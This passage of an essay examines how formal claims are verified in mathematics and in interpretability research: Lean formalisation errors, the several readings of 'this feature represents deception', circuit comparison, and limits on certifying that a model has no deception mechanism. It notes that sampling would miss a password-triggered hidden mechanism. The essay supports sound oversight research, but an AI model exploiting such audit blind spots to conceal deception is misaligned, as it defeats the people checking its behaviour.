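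No program can always detect the problem in advance. For one value of $n$, a program can search for a solution and will find one if it exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and no program can always tell which case holds. This is a form of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. If we had a device that answered every such question correctly, we could ask it about $n = 0$, then 1, then 2, and stop at the first $n$ without a solution. But if every $n$ has a solution, we would go on asking forever and never learn that $n_e$ doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that such a device is not enough when the polynomials have at least nine unknowns besides $n$. They make the problem harder without limit by nesting more layers of "for all" and "there is" in the definition.

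The theorem rules out a program that gives the right answer for every text, but not one that sometimes declines to answer. A recipient can also refuse any claim whose author hasn't proved that the things it mentions exist. Undecidability doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches either, since people found them by comparing the two texts. When Bastounis and colleagues directed GPT-6 Astra to each passage and asked about discrepancies, it described them in a little over three minutes.

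AI systems do worse when they alone check whether formal statements match the intended claims. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta claimed in its paper that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had been formalised. Jack McCarthy wrote on the Lean community's forum that he could not find any without a fatal error.

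### One sentence about a feature

The Navier–Stokes paper at least started from exact statements, unlike most mechanism claims. One such claim might be "this feature represents deception", about one feature in a sparse autoencoder's description of a language model. Before a program can check it, someone has to make at least five choices.

| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Prompts that instruct the model to lie | Ordinary conversations |
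| Intervention | Set the feature to zero | Give it the value it had on an honest answer |
| Metric | How often the model's answer is deceptive | How far one deceptive answer's score drops |
| Threshold | A 50 per cent reduction | A 90 per cent reduction |
| Meaning of the label | The answer is false | The answer is false, and the model gives the true one when asked differently |

With two options for each choice, the table already contains 32 formal statements, and a feature could satisfy some and fail others. A sixth choice comes before these, since "represents" might mean only that the feature is active when the model deceives. Checking that version requires no intervention, but it would hold even if the feature had no influence on the answer.

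The domain can change what a claim means in practice. Suppose the feature is active on 90 per cent of deceptive answers and 5 per cent of honest ones. If half the answers in the test set are deceptive, about 95 per cent of the answers that activate the feature are deceptive, but if only one answer in a thousand is deceptive, the figure is below 2 per cent. Someone who read "represents deception" and used the feature as an alarm in that second setting would get about 55 false alarms for every real one, even though the certificate for the test set was correct.

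The label is the hardest part. To measure anything about deceptive answers, someone has to mark which answers are deceptive. A feature that responds to honest mistakes could pass if they mark every false answer, and one that responds to fiction could pass if their examples come from stories in which a character lies. The formal statement contains only the marks, or a program that assigns them, so the result of the check would be the same if we renamed the label "falsehood" or "fiction".

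Even a well-chosen label can cover more cases than the feature detects. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that a feature may fail to fire on some examples of its concept because of absorption, in which a more specific feature fires instead. A deception feature, for example, might fire on lies about facts but not on lies about money. Checking whether the answers that activate the feature are deceptive would miss this, so the test must also measure what share of deceptive answers activate it.

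### When the choices change the verdict

Researchers have seen such choices change their results. Lan and colleagues, for example, report that the ranking of components can change depending on whether the metric uses raw scores or probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two answers. On some prompts, removing head A cuts the right answer's lead from 8 points to 5, which lowers its probability from 99.97 to 99.3 per cent. On others, removing head B cuts the lead from 1 point to 0, which lowers the probability from 73 to 50 per cent. Head A ranks higher by score and head B by probability, and both measures are in common use.

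The replacement input matters too. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) note that, for the indirect-object task, swapping the two names can make different heads appear necessary than changing the sentence template does. They add that validation studies by Miller and others had already found in 2024 that faithfulness scores and reported circuits depend on choices like these.

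Sheng and Fu studied a further step, comparing two circuits. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short Lean proofs, such as proving "*p* and *q*" from separate proofs of *p* and *q*. Because they had written the proof rules, they knew that the task stayed the same while names, distractors and methods varied. The main models had eight layers with 128 attention heads each. In some, training forced a share of the weights to zero, which tends to give smaller circuits.

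Sheng and Fu then asked whether an ordinary model and one with 75 per cent of its weights at zero used the same circuit. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance. The overlap between lists of the ten highest-scoring attention heads was much higher, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random.

Tied scores could produce this. In the extreme case where all 1,024 heads have the same score and the program takes the first ten on its list, two networks with nothing in common would share all ten. If the program chose at random, they would share 0.1 heads on average. A claim that two models "use the same heads" could therefore reflect the order in which a program stores its data.

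Some claims held up better. Sheng and Fu ranked the circuits of models that had gone through reinforcement learning from different starting points by size. The order stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. When they removed the components that appeared only in circuits for combined proof steps, the model got worse at combined steps but stayed about as good at single ones. Not every claim depends on choices about method, but a reader can't tell which ones do unless someone varies those choices.

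### Two explanations that pass the same test

Even when every choice is fixed, more than one explanation may fit. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when no amount of data can determine its value. According to Lan and colleagues, Méloux and others argued in 2025 that mechanisms may be non-identifiable in this sense, because several distinct circuits or abstractions can match the same behaviour equally well. In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, for example, two circuits with no component in common both reproduce the network's output. Sheng and Fu argue that a single task can have several circuits, citing work by Chen and others, who looked for circuits in a language model that overlap as little as possible.

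Lan and colleagues also cite 2025 theory by Sutter and others suggesting that causal abstraction can become too permissive to be informative. A tiny network shows how that could happen. It copies two input bits, $a$ and $b$, into two hidden units, and its last step outputs their exclusive or, $a \oplus b$.

According to the first explanation, the hidden layer stores $a$ and $b$, and the last step computes the answer. This explanation passes every interchange intervention.

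The second explanation is that the hidden layer already computes the answer, and the last step only outputs it. To test this, we need a rule that specifies where in the activations the answer is stored. The rule can describe the hidden layer by $a \oplus b$ and $b$ instead of $a$ and $b$. This loses no information, because $(a \oplus b) \oplus b = a$. For the input (1, 0), the answer is 1 and $b = 0$. If we replace that answer with the answer from (1, 1), which is 0, and keep $b = 0$, the hidden units become $a = 0$ and $b = 0$. The network then outputs 0, as the explanation predicts. The prediction holds for all 16 pairs of inputs, so the second explanation also passes every test.

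The two explanations contradict each other about where the network computes its answer, and running more trials can't show which is right. The second one passes because the rule for reading the activations does the computing that the hidden layer was supposed to do. In a large network, a flexible enough rule could do much more computing than this.

Researchers can limit the rule, for example by requiring each value to be stored in a single unit. The second explanation then fails. If we run the network on (0, 0) but replace the first unit's value with its value from (1, 1), the network outputs 1, but the answer for (1, 1) is 0. Networks often spread a value over many units, so the limit is an assumption about how they store information, and the verdict means little unless the formal statement includes it. It would also help if authors named the rival explanations that their test would have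 rejected, because passing a test is not very informative alone. False hypotheses can score perfectly under causal scrubbing, and a copy of the weights can pass as a replacement for any network.

### Can anyone certify that a mechanism is absent?

For safety, the claim people want most is often a negative one, such as "this model has no mechanism for deceiving its users".

Some claims of absence do have proofs. Viswanathan and colleagues proved that a single attention head, whatever its weights, cannot decide whether the number of 1s in its input is odd or even. He and colleagues ruled out every pair of heads as a circuit for some models and tasks. In both cases someone had defined exactly which mechanisms the claim excluded. "No mechanism for deception" excludes every arrangement of components that would count as such a mechanism, and nobody has a definition that covers them all.

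In the tiny network, whether the answer counts as stored depends on the definition. Neither hidden unit alone carries any information about the answer, so "no single unit stores the answer" is true, and checking four inputs is enough to prove it. But "the hidden layer does not store the answer" is false under the more flexible rule. A strict rule makes absence easy to prove but misses mechanisms stored in another form. Under a flexible rule, the mechanism will seem to be present almost everywhere, because any layer that keeps the necessary information can be read that way.

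Sampling can only bound how often a behaviour occurs. If 2,995 prompts drawn at random from some source produce no deceptive answers, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a thousand prompts from that source would produce one. The sample would almost certainly miss a mechanism that activates only on a particular ten-word password.

A limited claim of absence can still be useful. An auditor could certify that removing a given direction from the activations leaves the rate of deceptive answers on a stated set of prompts below some limit. This result would support a decision about the model on those prompts, but readers would be wrong to shorten it to "the model has no other way to deceive".

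### Reading back and auditing

Bastounis and colleagues object to checking the formal statement by translating it back into ordinary words and comparing the result with the original, because the back-translation may itself be unfaithful and someone still has to make the comparison. In the textbook example, a fluent translator would probably write "let $n_e$ be the smallest such $n$", which is what the author wrote and hides the mistake. A literal translator would reveal it by adding "or 0 if there is none".

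Eigner and colleagues treat back-translation only as a warning sign within a longer procedure they call a fidelity audit. Its main steps are as follows.

1. Before any tool runs, write down the claim in the author's words, with its objects, conditions and conclusion. If a phrase is ambiguous, list every reading.
2. Give the auditor only this record, the source and the finished formal files, so that the reasoning of whoever built them doesn't influence the audit.
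3. Search for known traps, such as extra axioms and default values for things that don't exist.
4. Translate each formal statement back literally.
5. Change one condition or constant at a time and run the check again. If it still passes when the change should matter, the check never used that condition.
6. Record every difference and propose a verdict: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided or not proven.

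A person states the claims at the start, reviews the chosen readings, decides what to do about each difference, and accepts or rejects the final verdicts.

Their worked example shows why a person has to choose between readings, because only the claim's author knows which one they meant. The claim was that the largest value of $xe^{-x}$ for $x \ge 0$ is 0.37. The true maximum is $1/e$, about 0.3679. Their system split the claim into two readings, and Lean proved both that the maximum is not exactly 0.37 and that it rounds to 0.37.

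The fifth step would work well for mechanism claims. Someone could audit the proof that a head gives more than half of its attention to the larger number by replacing the network's final stage with one that ignores the head. The proof would still pass, so it cannot show that the network uses the head to find its answer.

Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that in their system the same AI model writes the formal statements for every tool, the back-translations and the audit, so it may misread a claim the same way each time. If it does, the record will show no problem, and only a person who knows what the author meant will catch the error. They also acknowledge that they have not measured how many mismatches the audit finds or how long it takes, and that they did not run the full audit on their own example.

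Interpretability has no agreed procedure even at this level. Lan and colleagues point out that two conflicting accounts of networks that combine rearrangements both passed peer review before Wu and colleagues reconciled them. Lan and colleagues suggest checks for common mistakes, such as testing on random slices of data instead of hand-picked examples, and running the method on a random network to confirm that it fails. They also propose a public platform where researchers could post replications and criticisms at any time, and a system that records which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on.

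The checks would catch some bad choices of domain, and testing a random network would reveal a certificate that any network can pass, but none of them establishes what a label means. The platform is a proposal in a position paper, and Lan and colleagues caution against treating guidelines as a definitive test of correctness or trusting an auditing system before people have tried it out.

### What a person still has to read

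Premise 5 was that the statement the program checks is the claim its author meant. People have to establish this by reading, because no checker can. Gonthier estimated that only 0.2 per cent of his proof of the four color theorem needed human review, but the kind of text left to review matters more than the amount. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues, but the theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Gonthier's readers likewise already shared an idea of a map, and they had to compare his definitions with it.

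Some mechanism claims are nearly as easy to read. For the two-number network, a reader has to check one sentence, the formula for attention and the identity of the weights. For the indirect-object certificates, they have to check the sentence templates and names, the rule for swapping activations, the definition of success and the threshold. This takes perhaps an hour.

Shared definitions would further reduce how much people have to read. If researchers agreed on one formal definition of an interchange intervention, people could read it carefully once, and every later claim could refer to it. Readers would then need only the new parts of each claim, but they have to be able to find them. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends that people who publish AI-written Lean proofs keep the theorem statements in a separate directory and check the proofs against them. The same arrangement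 would suit mechanism claims.

Reading the statements of a thousand claims at five minutes each would take about 83 hours. Full reviews of the same claims, like those in Bai and colleagues' study, would take more than a working year.

The claim about deception is different because its definition includes a set of marked examples. If there are 2,000 answers and a reader spends a minute on each, checking the marks takes 33 hours, and a second reader may disagree with many of the marks. Even a full check would not settle whether the marks capture what people mean by deception. The same is true of "planning" in the Flathead River example.

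So premise 5 can hold for claims whose terms all refer to weights, activations and inputs that someone can list or generate, if a person reads the statement. When a claim is interesting because of a word like "deception", a person has to connect that word to the formal statement, and no proof covers that step. An author could make this step visible by publishing the formal statement and the result of checking it without using the word, then explaining separately why they think the word fits.
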